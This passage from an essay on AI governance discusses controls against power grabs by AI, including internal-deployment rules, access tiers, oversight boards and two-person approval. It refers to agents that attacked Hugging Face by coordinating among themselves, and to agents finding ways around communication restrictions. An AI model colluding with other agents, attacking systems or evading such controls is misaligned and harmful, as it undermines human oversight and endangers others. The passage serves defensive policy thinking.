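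Companies could also limit who may command large numbers of agents. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company might gather power unnoticed by using its most advanced systems only internally. They propose written rules on who can use such systems and for what, with different levels of access, and a board to oversee their use. Companies would also tell selected government agencies about a system's abilities and safety measures before using it internally, and would plan for emergencies with governments. They draw on rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which already restrict what people may do inside a laboratory. These precedents show that such restrictions are possible, but not how well they would work against a coup.

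Any such limit would have to be very low to catch a small conspiracy, which might need less computing power than an ordinary research team uses. A company could instead require a second person's approval for certain tasks, such as changing a model's loyalties or giving agents access to weapons, no matter how few agents were involved. A rule about commanders would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since no person had told them to work together. To stop a group like that, a company would have to restrict which agents can communicate and check that they have not found a way around the restriction.
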